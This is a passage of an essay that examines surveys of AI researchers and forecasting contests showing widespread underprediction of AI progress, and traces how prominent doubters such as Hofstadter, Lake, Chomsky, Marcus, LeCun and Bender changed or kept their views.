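| A model trained only on text could understand language | 51% | 49% |
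| A model that also gets images or sensor data could understand language | 67% | |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |

Respondents thought that nearly half of their colleagues believed in scaling, but only about one in six did, the largest gap on any question. When asked where the most influential advances of the next ten years would come from, 33% chose better ways of formulating problems and designing tasks, the most popular answer. Respondents had expected "hardware and data scaling" to be the most popular.

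The scaling statement was very strong, though. Agreeing with it meant believing that established techniques, given as much data and computing power as might exist this century, would be enough to solve any important real-world problem in NLP. The 83% who disagreed were not all predicting that progress would stall, since someone could have foreseen GPT-4 and still thought one important problem would remain. It's also unclear whether training on rewards for correct answers counts as an established technique of 2022, so the success of reasoning models doesn't settle whether the statement was correct.

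Some of the other statements had dates. For example, 30% of respondents expected an "NLP winter" within ten years, in which funding and job opportunities would fall by at least half from their peak. 61% thought that at least one of the five most-cited systems in 2030 would probably take clear inspiration from specific findings in linguistics or cognitive science. But neither statement specifies what a model will be able to do, so nobody can score these answers as forecasts of AI capabilities.

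### How closely the answers went together

Michael and colleagues also checked whether people who agreed with one statement tended to agree with another, using Spearman's rank correlation. For each statement, one orders the respondents from strongest disagreement to strongest agreement, and people who gave the same answer share a rank. If R and S are the ranks on two statements, the correlation is

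$$\rho_s=\frac{\text{cov}(R,S)}{\sigma_R\,\sigma_S}.$$

The rank correlation is 1 if both statements put people in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and 0 if the ranks show no tendency to rise or fall together. Its square is the share of the variation in one set of ranks that a straight-line relationship with the other set accounts for.

| View | Other view | Correlation | Shared rank variance |
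|---|---|---|---|
| A text-only model could understand language | Scaling will solve practically any important problem | +0.30 | 9% |
| A text-only model could understand language | Recent progress is a significant step toward AGI | +0.42 | 18% |
| A text-only model could understand language | Linguistic structure is necessary | −0.38 | 14% |
| A text-only model could understand language | The field focuses too much on scale | −0.35 | 12% |
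| Linguistic structure is necessary | The field focuses too much on scale | +0.34 | 12% |
| Private firms have too much influence | The field focuses too much on scale | +0.43 | 18% |

A correlation of 0.30 is noticeable in a large group but predicts any one person's answers poorly. If two yes-or-no questions each split people evenly, a correlation of 0.30 would mean that 65% of those who said yes to the first also said yes to the second, compared with 35% of those who said no to the first. With 327 respondents, each correlation has a margin of error of about 0.1.

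So researchers' theoretical views were loosely correlated with their expectations of scale. Michael and colleagues suggest that there were distinct "LM optimist" and "LM pessimist" positions on language models (LMs), but warn that individuals don't divide cleanly into these camps. They also looked for groups of answers that varied together across the whole survey. The most prominent group, called "Scaling Maximalism", accounted for only 11.7% of the variation.

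Part of the link may come from the wording. The statement about understanding was about what a text-only model could do "given enough data and computational resources", so it was already partly about scale. Michael and colleagues also deliberately left "understand" undefined, so people who expected large models to perform well may have been readier to use the word.

The totals also show that these theories can explain only part of the doubt. Since 51% thought a text-only model could understand language and only 17% accepted the scaling statement, at least about two thirds of the first group must have rejected it. At least a third of all respondents rejected it even though they did not think linguistic structure was necessary. They must have had other reasons, such as expecting the field to need better learning algorithms.

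### Scale and corporate influence

The belief that the field focuses too much on scale correlated most strongly with the belief that private firms have too much influence, and also correlated with concern about the carbon footprint of training large models (+0.38). Perhaps many researchers disliked scaling because only rich companies could afford it, rather than because of a theory about language. Academics made up 73% of respondents, and 82% of academics thought firms had too much influence, compared with 58% of respondents in industry.

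This explanation works better for the complaint than for the expectation, because someone can resent the attention that scaling gets and still think it will succeed. Michael and colleagues list the 20 strongest correlations between different parts of the survey. The correlation between corporate influence and the statement that scaling will solve practically any problem isn't among them, so it can be no stronger than about 0.28, slightly below the 0.30 for the view that text-only models could understand language. But both this difference and the one between 0.43 and 0.35 for the complaint are well within the margin of error.

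Correlations also don't show what caused what. A theory about meaning could lead someone to doubt scaling, but watching large models improve could also change their theory, or something else could affect both. Among respondents in the United States, 61% thought that a text-only model could understand language, compared with 31% in Europe, so where people trained and whom they talk to may matter. Americans were heavily overrepresented in the survey, so its overall figure of 51% is probably too high for the field as a whole. Michael and colleagues suggest reading the answers as something between belief and signalling, since people may agree with a statement because they identify with the camp they associate with it.

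### People who study recombination

*Toward Compositional Behavior in Neural Models* (McCurdy, Soulos and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of researchers with a professional interest in one of these theories. The team, which included Smolensky, who had answered Fodor and Pylyshyn decades earlier, contacted researchers who had recently published on compositionality, including in papers that cited Lake and Baroni's SCAN test. In November and December 2022, 79 people completed the survey. It defined compositional behaviour roughly as handling a whole input correctly whenever the model handles its parts correctly, alone or in other combinations.

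Of the respondents, 88% said the transformers of the time didn't do this well enough, and 81% doubted that larger models and more data would fix it. Most (73%) thought the network itself would have to change. But only 40% thought explicit symbols would be necessary, so about half or more of those who doubted scale didn't think Marcus's remedy was necessary. Another 43% thought changes outside the network, such as better prompts or training data, would probably be enough. Least-to-most prompting had already worked this way on SCAN.

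One cluster of respondents, 15% of the sample or about 12 people, combined nearly all the older doubts. They wanted built-in symbols, firmly rejected scale as a solution, and were the most likely to think that evaluating compositional behaviour requires checking how a model's representations connect to the world. Three quarters of all respondents rejected this requirement, which suggests that most of them treated recombination and grounding as separate problems.

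The 81% figure calls for some caution because people who expect scale to solve compositionality have less reason to study it. The statement about scale also said that no further interventions would be needed, so researchers who agreed would have come close to saying that their own work was unnecessary. McCurdy and colleagues point out that the earlier NLP survey found similar doubt across the wider field. But that survey's statement was easier to reject because it covered practically every important problem, not just compositionality.

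OpenAI released ChatGPT halfway through the survey and GPT-4 the following March. McCurdy and colleagues therefore contacted 65 of the participants in July and August 2023 and invited them to update their answers. Of the fifteen who replied, ten said their views hadn't changed and five revised some answers, two of them enough to move to a different cluster.

McCurdy and colleagues conclude that the original answers were still representative. The evidence for this is weak, because 50 people didn't reply and we don't know whether their views had changed. Even if the 15 who replied were a random sample, the share who had changed their views could be anywhere from about 12% to 62%. The replies show that some specialists kept their views after seeing GPT-4, as several better-known doubters did.

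### The AAAI survey of 2025

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a US scientific society, surveyed its community for a report on the future of AI research. AAAI (2025) received answers from 475 people, 67% of them mainly in academia. Fortune (2025) reports that over three quarters thought "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely to produce AGI. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* puts the figure at 76% but presents it as a verdict on large language models, although the question was broader. By the time the results appeared in March 2025, current approaches included the first reasoning models.

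AAAI also asked what minimum share of symbolic techniques human-level reasoning would require, and 61.8% of those who answered said at least half. Scientific American reports that most members thought AI would need "a heavy dose" of this older approach. However, only about 55% of respondents answered the questions on reasoning, so those who said at least half were about a third of all respondents. "Half symbolic" is also hard to define, given the dispute over how to classify models that run Python programs.

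The questions about embodiment have the same problem. Among those who answered, 75% agreed that embodiment is important for the future of AI research, but only 31% of respondents chose to answer this part, and AAAI warns of the resulting bias.

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who helped organise the report, gave Live Science a theoretical reason for doubting scale. He said current approaches all train large feedforward circuits, in which signals pass in one direction from input to output. In his view, such circuits are a poor way to represent concepts, so they have to be enormous, need vast amounts of data, and still leave gaps. His example was supposedly superhuman Go programs that ordinary players can beat.

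The Go example is good evidence that a system can play extremely well on average and still have surprising gaps. But at least the proved limit on what a single pass can compute does not apply to models that write out their reasoning. Russell also said that the gains from scaling since GPT-4 had been "incremental and expensive". They may well have been expensive, but the mathematical results of 2026 make it hard to call the progress since GPT-4 incremental, even if scaling in the narrow sense was only part of the cause.

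### Research field and timelines

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, compared researchers in different lines of work. The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. It had 111 respondents, about 10% of those invited. The table shows average agreement on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

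| Statement | AI safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |

Safety researchers had more faith in existing methods and were much less likely to dismiss AGI as distant. This is consistent with views about methods shaping expectations about timing. But the sample probably included only seven safety researchers, since their averages are all multiples of one seventh, and most of them came through a single fellowship in Cambridge. People may also go into AI safety because they already expect powerful AI soon.

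The other two groups don't fit the pattern. People in industry had slightly less faith in existing methods than academics, but were also slightly less likely to agree that AGI is too far away to worry about. That statement is a poor measure of timelines, because answers depend on both when people expect AGI and what they think deserves worry. Field also asked about timing directly, but asked when people should build AGI rather than when they will.

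*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, argues that experts' timelines differ partly because the experts disagree about whether scaling current designs will be enough. Both sides, it says, expect benchmark scores to keep rising but disagree about whether the improvement will carry over to genuinely new tasks. If that's right, two researchers with opposite theories might predict nearly the same score for next year. A survey could check this by asking each researcher both what they think networks lack and what score they expect on a named test by a given date.

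## Forecasting contests: underprediction without the theories

Among NLP researchers, theoretical views were only loosely linked to expectations about scaling. Forecasting contests provide another way to check whether theories about mind and language caused the underprediction. Most people who forecast for a living or as a serious hobby have no stake in whether thought needs symbols or words need grounding. If the theories were the cause, these forecasters should have done better than the theorists.

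### The Hypermind contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. Forecasters predicted the highest score any AI system would reach on each of four tests by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Two of the tests were MATH, a set of problems from high-school mathematics competitions, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. The other two involved recognising actions in short videos and classifying pictures that someone had altered slightly to fool the network.

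| Test | Best score in 2021 | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 44% | 57.1% | 68% |
| Videos | | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Altered pictures | | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, the forecasters thought it extremely unlikely that any model would pass 20% on MATH. They were too optimistic only about the test with altered pictures, which is the closest to the doubters' old complaint that networks fail on inputs unlike their training data.

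Hypermind's software limited how much uncertainty forecasters could express, which made some forecasts look more confident than the forecasters were. But Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 for a forecast without that limit from Samotsvety, a group with a strong track record. Samotsvety gave only about a one in four chance that the best MATH score would exceed 50% even in 2026. Steinhardt had been more pessimistic still. When the Hypermind forecasters predicted 52% for 2025, he wasn't sure his own range would have reached 50%.

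Timing exaggerated the error on MATH, because Google published the 50.3% result on the day the question closed. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022), which reported that result, lists 6.9% as the previous best published score. A day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have looked too high. The timing doesn't excuse the forecast for MMLU or Samotsvety's forecast for 2026.

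### The estimate of 10³⁵ parameters

The people who made the MATH test had also expected slow progress from size. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, a paper that Steinhardt co-wrote, tested versions of GPT-2 and GPT-3. GPT-2 scored 5.4% with 0.1 billion parameters and 6.9% with 1.5 billion. That is about 1.3 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size, so a straight line through the two scores is

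$$\text{score}(N)\approx 6.9+1.28\,\log_{10}\!\left(\frac{N}{1.5\times10^{9}}\right).$$

To reach 40%, the score of a computer science student who didn't especially like mathematics, a model would need about 26 more tenfold increases, or 10³⁵ parameters. Hendrycks and colleagues called this impractical and concluded that the field would need new algorithms.

This was a measured trend, and the paper offered no theory of what networks lack. It predicted that larger transformers would solve most other text-based tests, including a difficult one on logic.

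A straight line is pessimistic, because test scores tend to rise slowly at first and faster in the middle. If each tenfold increase in size instead multiplies the odds of a right answer by the same factor, about 1.25 for the GPT-2 scores, the estimate falls to about 10¹⁹ parameters. That is still more than three million times the size of Kimi K3.

Google's Minerva, a model with 540 billion parameters, reached 50.3%. Lewkowycz and colleagues made it by training PaLM further on mathematical web pages and scientific papers. They also had Minerva write many solutions to each problem and took the most common answer, which helps because wrong solutions tend to reach different answers.

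| Parameters | PaLM | Minerva | Minerva, most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

Extending the GPT-2 trend line to 540 billion parameters gives 10.2%, and PaLM scored 8.8% at that size. The conditions differed, but the extrapolation seems to have been roughly right about the effect of size alone. It did not account for the effect of training on mathematical text, which also increased the gain from size. Going from the smallest model to the largest added 7 points for PaLM and almost 20 for Minerva, which was trained on such text.

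Hendrycks and colleagues had themselves found that extra training on mathematics exercises let their smallest model match one 130 times larger. They also found that their models did worse when they wrote out their steps before answering. That result was a poor guide to later progress, since Minerva wrote out its steps on every problem.

### Forecasts for the second year

In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own predictions for June 2023, with his reasons, in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*. He and his research group had spent an hour on them. The best MATH score was 69.6%, slightly below his median prediction, and the best MMLU score was 86.4%, somewhat above his median for that benchmark. The crowd on Metaculus did about as well. The Hypermind forecasters did reasonably well on MATH but again predicted far too low a score on MMLU.

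*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* concludes that machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved by the second year, while superforecasters (generalists with excellent forecasting records) kept underestimating progress. The evidence for improvement is weak because it depends heavily on one researcher's answers to two questions.

### The Persuasion Tournament

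A larger comparison comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear war. The table shows the probability each group gave to what later happened, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

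| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts' forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' on all four outcomes. The experts may have known more about AI, or they may just have been more optimistic about technology. Both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air by 2024, and the experts overestimated it by more. They expected 0.60 million tonnes a year and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the result was 0.01 million. Across all 38 resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

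Some of the superforecasters' errors came from missing recent results. In the first stage of the tournament, they gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55%, although Minerva had already reached 50.3% or was about to. One participant later cited the Hypermind contest as a warning not to underestimate progress.

### Where the generalists' doubt came from

The contests show that people could underpredict AI progress without holding a theory of language. The superforecasters had no such theory to defend, and they were further off than the experts. So when a doubter held a theory and made a low forecast, that doesn't by itself show that the theory produced the forecast.

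But the generalists may have absorbed the specialists' doubt. Forecasters routinely look up what specialists think, and anyone who read the MATH paper in 2021 would have read that larger models would not solve the test. If the specialists' doubt came from a theory, that theory could have influenced people who had never heard of it.

On at least one question in the tournament, the superforecasters influenced the experts more than the reverse. When asked how much the most expensive training run would cost by 2030, the experts began with much higher estimates than the superforecasters and lowered them after the groups had argued. The superforecasters raised theirs only a little. However, that question was about spending, so it is little evidence of who influenced whom on what models could learn.

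The forecasters' written reasons could help settle this. The Forecasting Research Institute rewarded participants for explaining their forecasts persuasively, so the tournament produced many written arguments. Someone could sort these by whether they rely on an ability networks supposedly lack, a measured trend, the usual pace of change or an expert's opinion, and then compare forecasts on the same question. If people who cited trends gave forecasts as low as those who cited a missing ability, the theories added little to the underprediction. If the generalists mainly repeated the experts' arguments for their low forecasts, they were not an independent comparison group. Forecasts made before the groups exchanged views would be the most useful.

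In a better test, organisers would randomly assign forecasters to receive either past scores alone or past scores along with the theoretical arguments.

### Other explanations

Forecasters may have underestimated how much computation companies would buy. Both groups in the tournament ended up expecting the most expensive training run in 2030 to cost about $100 million to $180 million, but Sam Altman said in 2023 that GPT-4 had already cost more than $100 million. Open Philanthropy (2023) found that forecasters in an earlier Metaculus tournament underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing. However, the computing questions covered things like the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, so they are weak evidence about AI training.

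The benchmarks may have been easier than they looked, as Winograd schemas were. This could explain MMLU better than an Olympiad gold medal.

New training methods may have broken the trends that people were extending, which is what happened with Minerva and later with reasoning models.

Forecasters may also have become cautious after earlier waves of AI hype, and caution usually makes forecasts more accurate. In the Persuasion Tournament, individual forecasters did not outperform a simple rule that predicted no change. But the same forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology, so they weren't cautious about technology in general.

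A 2016 survey of AI researchers offers some evidence that they had doubts specific to language. Planned Obsolescence reports that language and programming then advanced faster than the researchers expected, while games and robotics advanced more slowly. Belief in theories about what networks can't do with language would explain this pattern, but so would the sudden growth in spending on language models.

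### More accurate forecasts for 2025

At the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey about the coming year. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with what happened.

| Test | Score at the time | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
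| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

These forecasters expected large gains, and their forecasts were mostly close. They were an unusual group, recruited mainly through a newsletter and posts about AI, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Belief in fast progress does not seem to explain their accuracy, since the respondents who expected such machines after 2030 did about as well as the others, or very slightly better.

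The survey's respondents also had more evidence than the forecasters of 2021. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%.

The reasons people gave for their low Cybench forecasts had little to do with theories of mind. Some thought the test was hard, and others expected companies to avoid advertising that their models were good at hacking. The worst underestimate was for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, where the median forecast was $16 billion and the result was $30.4 billion. Arguments about compositionality or grounding don't explain why people who believed in rapid progress were off by almost half.

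Bolder forecasts did overshoot. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) note in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that their scenario had forecast a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. With more data, they raised their estimate of the overall pace of progress from 65% to about 75% of the pace they had predicted.

### Forecasts for 2026

Forecasts for 2026 were too low again, at least for coding and mathematics. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% shortly after the survey closed. The test had only 15 problems, so a single problem moves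 the score by almost seven points.

The panel also forecast time horizons, a measure from the evaluation group METR. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of software task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The longest in spring 2026 was 1.5 hours, and the median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 from superforecasters. Before the survey closed, METR put Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Superforecasters were by then the more optimistic group, expecting an 80% time horizon of eight hours by 2028, while experts expected it by 2030.

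Even specialists in AI forecasting found progress hard to predict. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra predicted that the 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. A month later, after a new model had scored about 12 hours, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that her forecast already looked much too low, and guessed over 100 hours. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports up to 27 hours for public models. That is close to her first forecast, though METR used a new and harder set of tasks.

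The errors were largest in mathematics. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports having predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, more than most of the panel expected. The best score was 94% by September. Todd also reports that in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd notes that OpenAI announced a solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow in September 2026. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize problem, followed in November.

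Marcus had called a forecast of such results "pure fantasy", so a leading doubter and the typical researcher were both wrong. Todd, who expected fast progress, had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. This was partly because he thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights, which is a mild version of the doubters' argument.

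## How leading doubters changed or kept their views after ChatGPT

When a forecast based on a theory turns out to be wrong, the forecaster can revise the prediction, revise the theory, or change the subject of the claim, for example from what machines can do to how people learn. Leading doubters did all three after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The mathematical results of autumn 2026 were harder for the remaining doubters to explain.

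### Hofstadter and Lake

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Hofstadter guessed that no program would beat everyone at chess unless it had general intelligence. He was proved wrong in 1997, when Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat Kasparov. He still expected human-level AI to be very far off, and in June 2022 he called GPT-3 clueless.

A year later Hofstadter had changed his mind. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* quotes at length from a podcast interview in which he recalled the computers of about 1960, when one typing error could ruin a program. They had convinced him that machines would take hundreds of years to come anywhere near the human mind. He now said he was watching his "most core beliefs about the world start collapsing". He thought AI might eclipse people in 5 years or in 20, but admitted he had no way of knowing. The post adds that he had been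 saying similar things in private since at least 2014, so ChatGPT can't be the only cause.

Hofstadter also gave up part of his theory, saying he would never have thought that deep thinking could come out of a network whose signals travel in only one direction. His book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* is largely about "strange loops", in which a system refers back to itself. In *LLMs and self-referentiality*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) writes that he and many other readers concluded from the book that self-reference would be central to building AI. He thinks developers succeeded without ever building it in, and that the models' ability to discuss themselves was a by-product.

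Hofstadter may have conceded slightly more than he needed to. A single pass through a transformer goes in one direction, but each token the model produces becomes part of the input for the next pass. Aaronson considers this feedback but does not count it as self-reference, and it is certainly much simpler than anything Hofstadter had in mind.

Hofstadter kept one older objection. The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the nature of truth* (2023) quotes him calling it "a deep mistake" to treat systems with no experience outside text as perfectly reliable authorities about the world. He could hold this view about how far to trust the models and still expect them to surpass people.

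Brenden Lake's change of view was less dramatic, and it came partly from his own experiments. In 2016 he and three colleagues argued in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* that a human-like learner needs some early grasp of objects and other minds, as well as the ability to recombine parts. One example was a network that had played the video game Frostbite for 924 hours, compared with about two hours for the human players. SCAN, published the next year, added evidence for this view.

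By 2025 Lake had co-written *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* as one of five equal contributors. Griffiths and colleagues hold people and networks to the same standard, and by that standard people aren't perfectly systematic. Deeply nested sentences confuse people, just as long inputs cause trouble for networks, and people are only about as good as AI models at checking whether a picture matches a complicated description. The paper concludes that the abilities of modern networks undermine the old argument that human thought must use symbols. It still finds a gap in compositionality, though one "smaller than ever before".

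So Lake revised both a theory about the mind and an expectation about machines. He kept his complaint about Frostbite, that networks need far too much experience. Griffiths and colleagues propose training networks in ways closer to how children learn.

### The linguists' debate

In *Syntactic Structures* (1957), Chomsky compared "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with the same words in reverse order. He argued that any statistical model would rule out both as equally remote from English, because neither had ever occurred. In 2000 Fernando Pereira tested this with a simple statistical model trained on newspaper text. It gave the grammatical version about 200,000 times the probability of the reversed one.

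By the time of GPT-3, Chomsky's main objection was that such systems don't explain human language. In remarks that Marcus published in May 2022, Chomsky compared GPT-3 to a physicist whose whole theory is "anything goes", which fits impossible laws of nature as well as the real ones. He thought that a system that can learn impossible languages likewise explains nothing about why people have the languages they do.

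Chomsky and two co-authors repeated the argument in *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, an essay published in the *New York Times* in March 2023. They wrote that programs like ChatGPT can describe and predict but can't explain, because explaining something means saying what could not be the case. Test scores couldn't refute most of this argument, because most of it is about science and the human mind.

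But in the essay, Chomsky and his co-authors also guessed that a program that can't explain the rules of syntax might well misinterpret "John is too stubborn to talk to". That sentence means that nobody can talk to John, whereas "John is too stubborn to talk" means that John won't talk. Current chatbots interpret the first sentence correctly and can explain the difference. Chomsky had a stroke in June 2023, so he had little chance to respond to later models.

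Steven Piantadosi replied to the essay in March 2023, the month it appeared, with *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*. He argued that language models had learned English syntax without any built-in principles of grammar, which Chomsky's followers had long said was impossible. He also argued that the models count as scientific theories, because they make precise predictions about which sentences people will find natural, and researchers can compare them. He accepted that the models were trained on far more language than any child hears.

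The linguist Roni Katzir answered that a theory of grammar has to separate what is ungrammatical from what is merely unlikely. "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died" follows the rules of English although nobody would say it, while people often say "There's two dogs outside", which breaks a rule. A language model gives each sentence a single probability, which mixes grammaticality with likelihood. Tests with matched pairs of sentences partly get around this, since both sentences contain nearly the same words, but they only show which sentence the model gives the higher probability.

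In *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models* (2025), Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald reject both the view that language models tell us nothing about human language and the view that they make linguistics unnecessary. They treat a model much as a biologist treats a fruit fly, which differs from a person but is easier to experiment on. Both had worked on a 2024 study in which a small GPT-2 learned real English more easily than impossible variants. That study tests Chomsky's objection directly, although later results with more languages went against its finding.

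This debate is largely no longer about whether networks will stall. Linguists earlier claimed that a learner without the right built-in structure would fail, and that kind of doubt led people to underpredict AI progress. Their later claims are not doubts of this kind, because a linguist can agree with Katzir and still expect models to write flawless English.

### Marcus on money and on the Riemann hypothesis

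Marcus's *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (March 2022) argued that deep learning works best when rough results are good enough and mistakes don't matter much, and that more data would not make it trustworthy. Some prominent people made fun of the title. According to Marcus in Fortune (2025), LeCun joked that cars with AI driving assistance "aren't hitting walls", and Sam Altman wished for "the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic".

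After ChatGPT, Marcus kept his theory and put more emphasis on reliability and money. In *‘Not on the Best Path’*, an interview with Hoffmann, he said that language models had reached "a point of diminishing returns". In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) writes that he has been warning since August 2023 that generative AI might fail financially. On 13 November, he pointed to falling share prices, including a 54% drop over six months for the data centre company CoreWeave. He admitted that high valuations had lasted "a *lot* longer" than he expected.

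A week later came the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called it "truly, genuinely amazing" and then gave reasons not to read too much into it:

- Alpöge, a gifted mathematician, guided the work for months, and current AI couldn't have done it alone.
- The proof relied on Lean and on its library of more than two million lines of mathematics, which hundreds of people or more had built up over years.
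- A computer can check a mathematical proof, but it can't check most work in medicine, business or robotics in the same way.

He compared the result to Deep Blue's victory, a feat of brute force that didn't carry over to much else.

Marcus's point about checking is his best. It is consistent with models' uneven results on open-ended work, and he links to a similar prediction he made in 2024.

The point about guidance is true of this proof but applies less to AI in general. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a comparison in *Quanta* between Alpöge's months of work and the 377 results OpenAI released in October. Those problems were less famous, but most of the results came from a single prompt, without anyone steering the model.

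The comparison with Deep Blue is weak, because Claude is a general language model that also writes software and answers questions about medicine.

Marcus also describes the proof as 250,000 pages long, as many people did after Alpöge gave that figure. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge later said the figure was a joke and that the real length is about 60,000 pages. The correction hardly affects the argument, since 60,000 pages is still too long for anyone to read easily.

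### LeCun and the four-year-old

LeCun's advice has changed little. In June 2022, his paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* proposed that machines should learn "world models", networks that predict what will happen next in the physical world and what an action would change. He pointed out that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that LeCun left Meta after 12 years to build such models at a new company, AMI, which raised a reported $1 billion in its first funding round.

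His usual argument compares how much data children and models receive. In the version he gave on a podcast in March 2024, a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 20 million bytes per second:

$$16{,}000\ \text{hours}\times 3{,}600\ \text{seconds}\times 2\times10^{7}\ \text{bytes}\approx 1.2\times10^{15}\ \text{bytes}.$$

A language model of the time trained on about 10¹³ tokens of two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes, so the child had received more than 50 times as much data.

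The comparison depends heavily on the estimates. In later slides LeCun put the optic nerve at 2 million bytes per second and the text at nearly 10¹⁴ bytes, which makes the two amounts almost equal. Most of what the eye sends is also repetitive, because one moment looks much like the next. LeCun replies that a learner without labels needs this repetition. But children who are blind from birth learn to talk and find their way around without any of these bytes, so the calculation can't show that a learner needs them.

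Yann LeCun has changed his view of what language models can't do. In January 2022 he said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that an object on a table moves with the table. In Seoul on 12 October 2026 he pointed instead to robots and cars. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he said that language had turned out to be easy for machines and the real world had not. He granted that language models do very well at programming and mathematics, which in his view involve predictable sequences.

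That is a substantial concession from someone who had used a formula for compounding errors to argue that models writing one token at a time were doomed.

The Riemann proof did not change Yann LeCun's conclusion. In *« La superintelligence est en train d'arriver »*, Imperatrice (2026) reports that he responded to talk of superintelligence by saying that an AI that still can't drive is an odd sort of superintelligence. On 30 November 2026, the portal 新浪网 reported him as saying that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence (*杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能*).

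LeCun also has new evidence. *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* (Cadot, 2026) describes an October study in which he and Randall Balestriero claim that a small model with the right data forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times larger. If so, the kind of data can matter more than model size. It would take a working robot or car to show that the better picture leads to better behaviour.

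### Bender

Bender has kept her theory and her description of the models. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which she and three co-authors published in March 2021, described a language model as "haphazardly stitching together" sequences of words from its training data, without reference to meaning. In *The AI Con* (2025), she and the sociologist Alex Hanna call chatbots "synthetic text extruding machines". The book is mainly about hype and harm to workers and the public. The 2021 paper was already largely about the social and environmental costs of large models.

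Torres notes that Aaronson titled his post on the Riemann proof "The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis". The proof doesn't refute Bender's claim about meaning, because Lean can certify a proof whether or not the program that wrote it understood anything. But it does count against the word "haphazardly", because putting together pieces of old text at random would not produce 17 million lines that pass every check. Random assembly also wouldn't explain why researchers who look inside language models find words sorted by their role in the sentence.

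### Mitchell and Sutton

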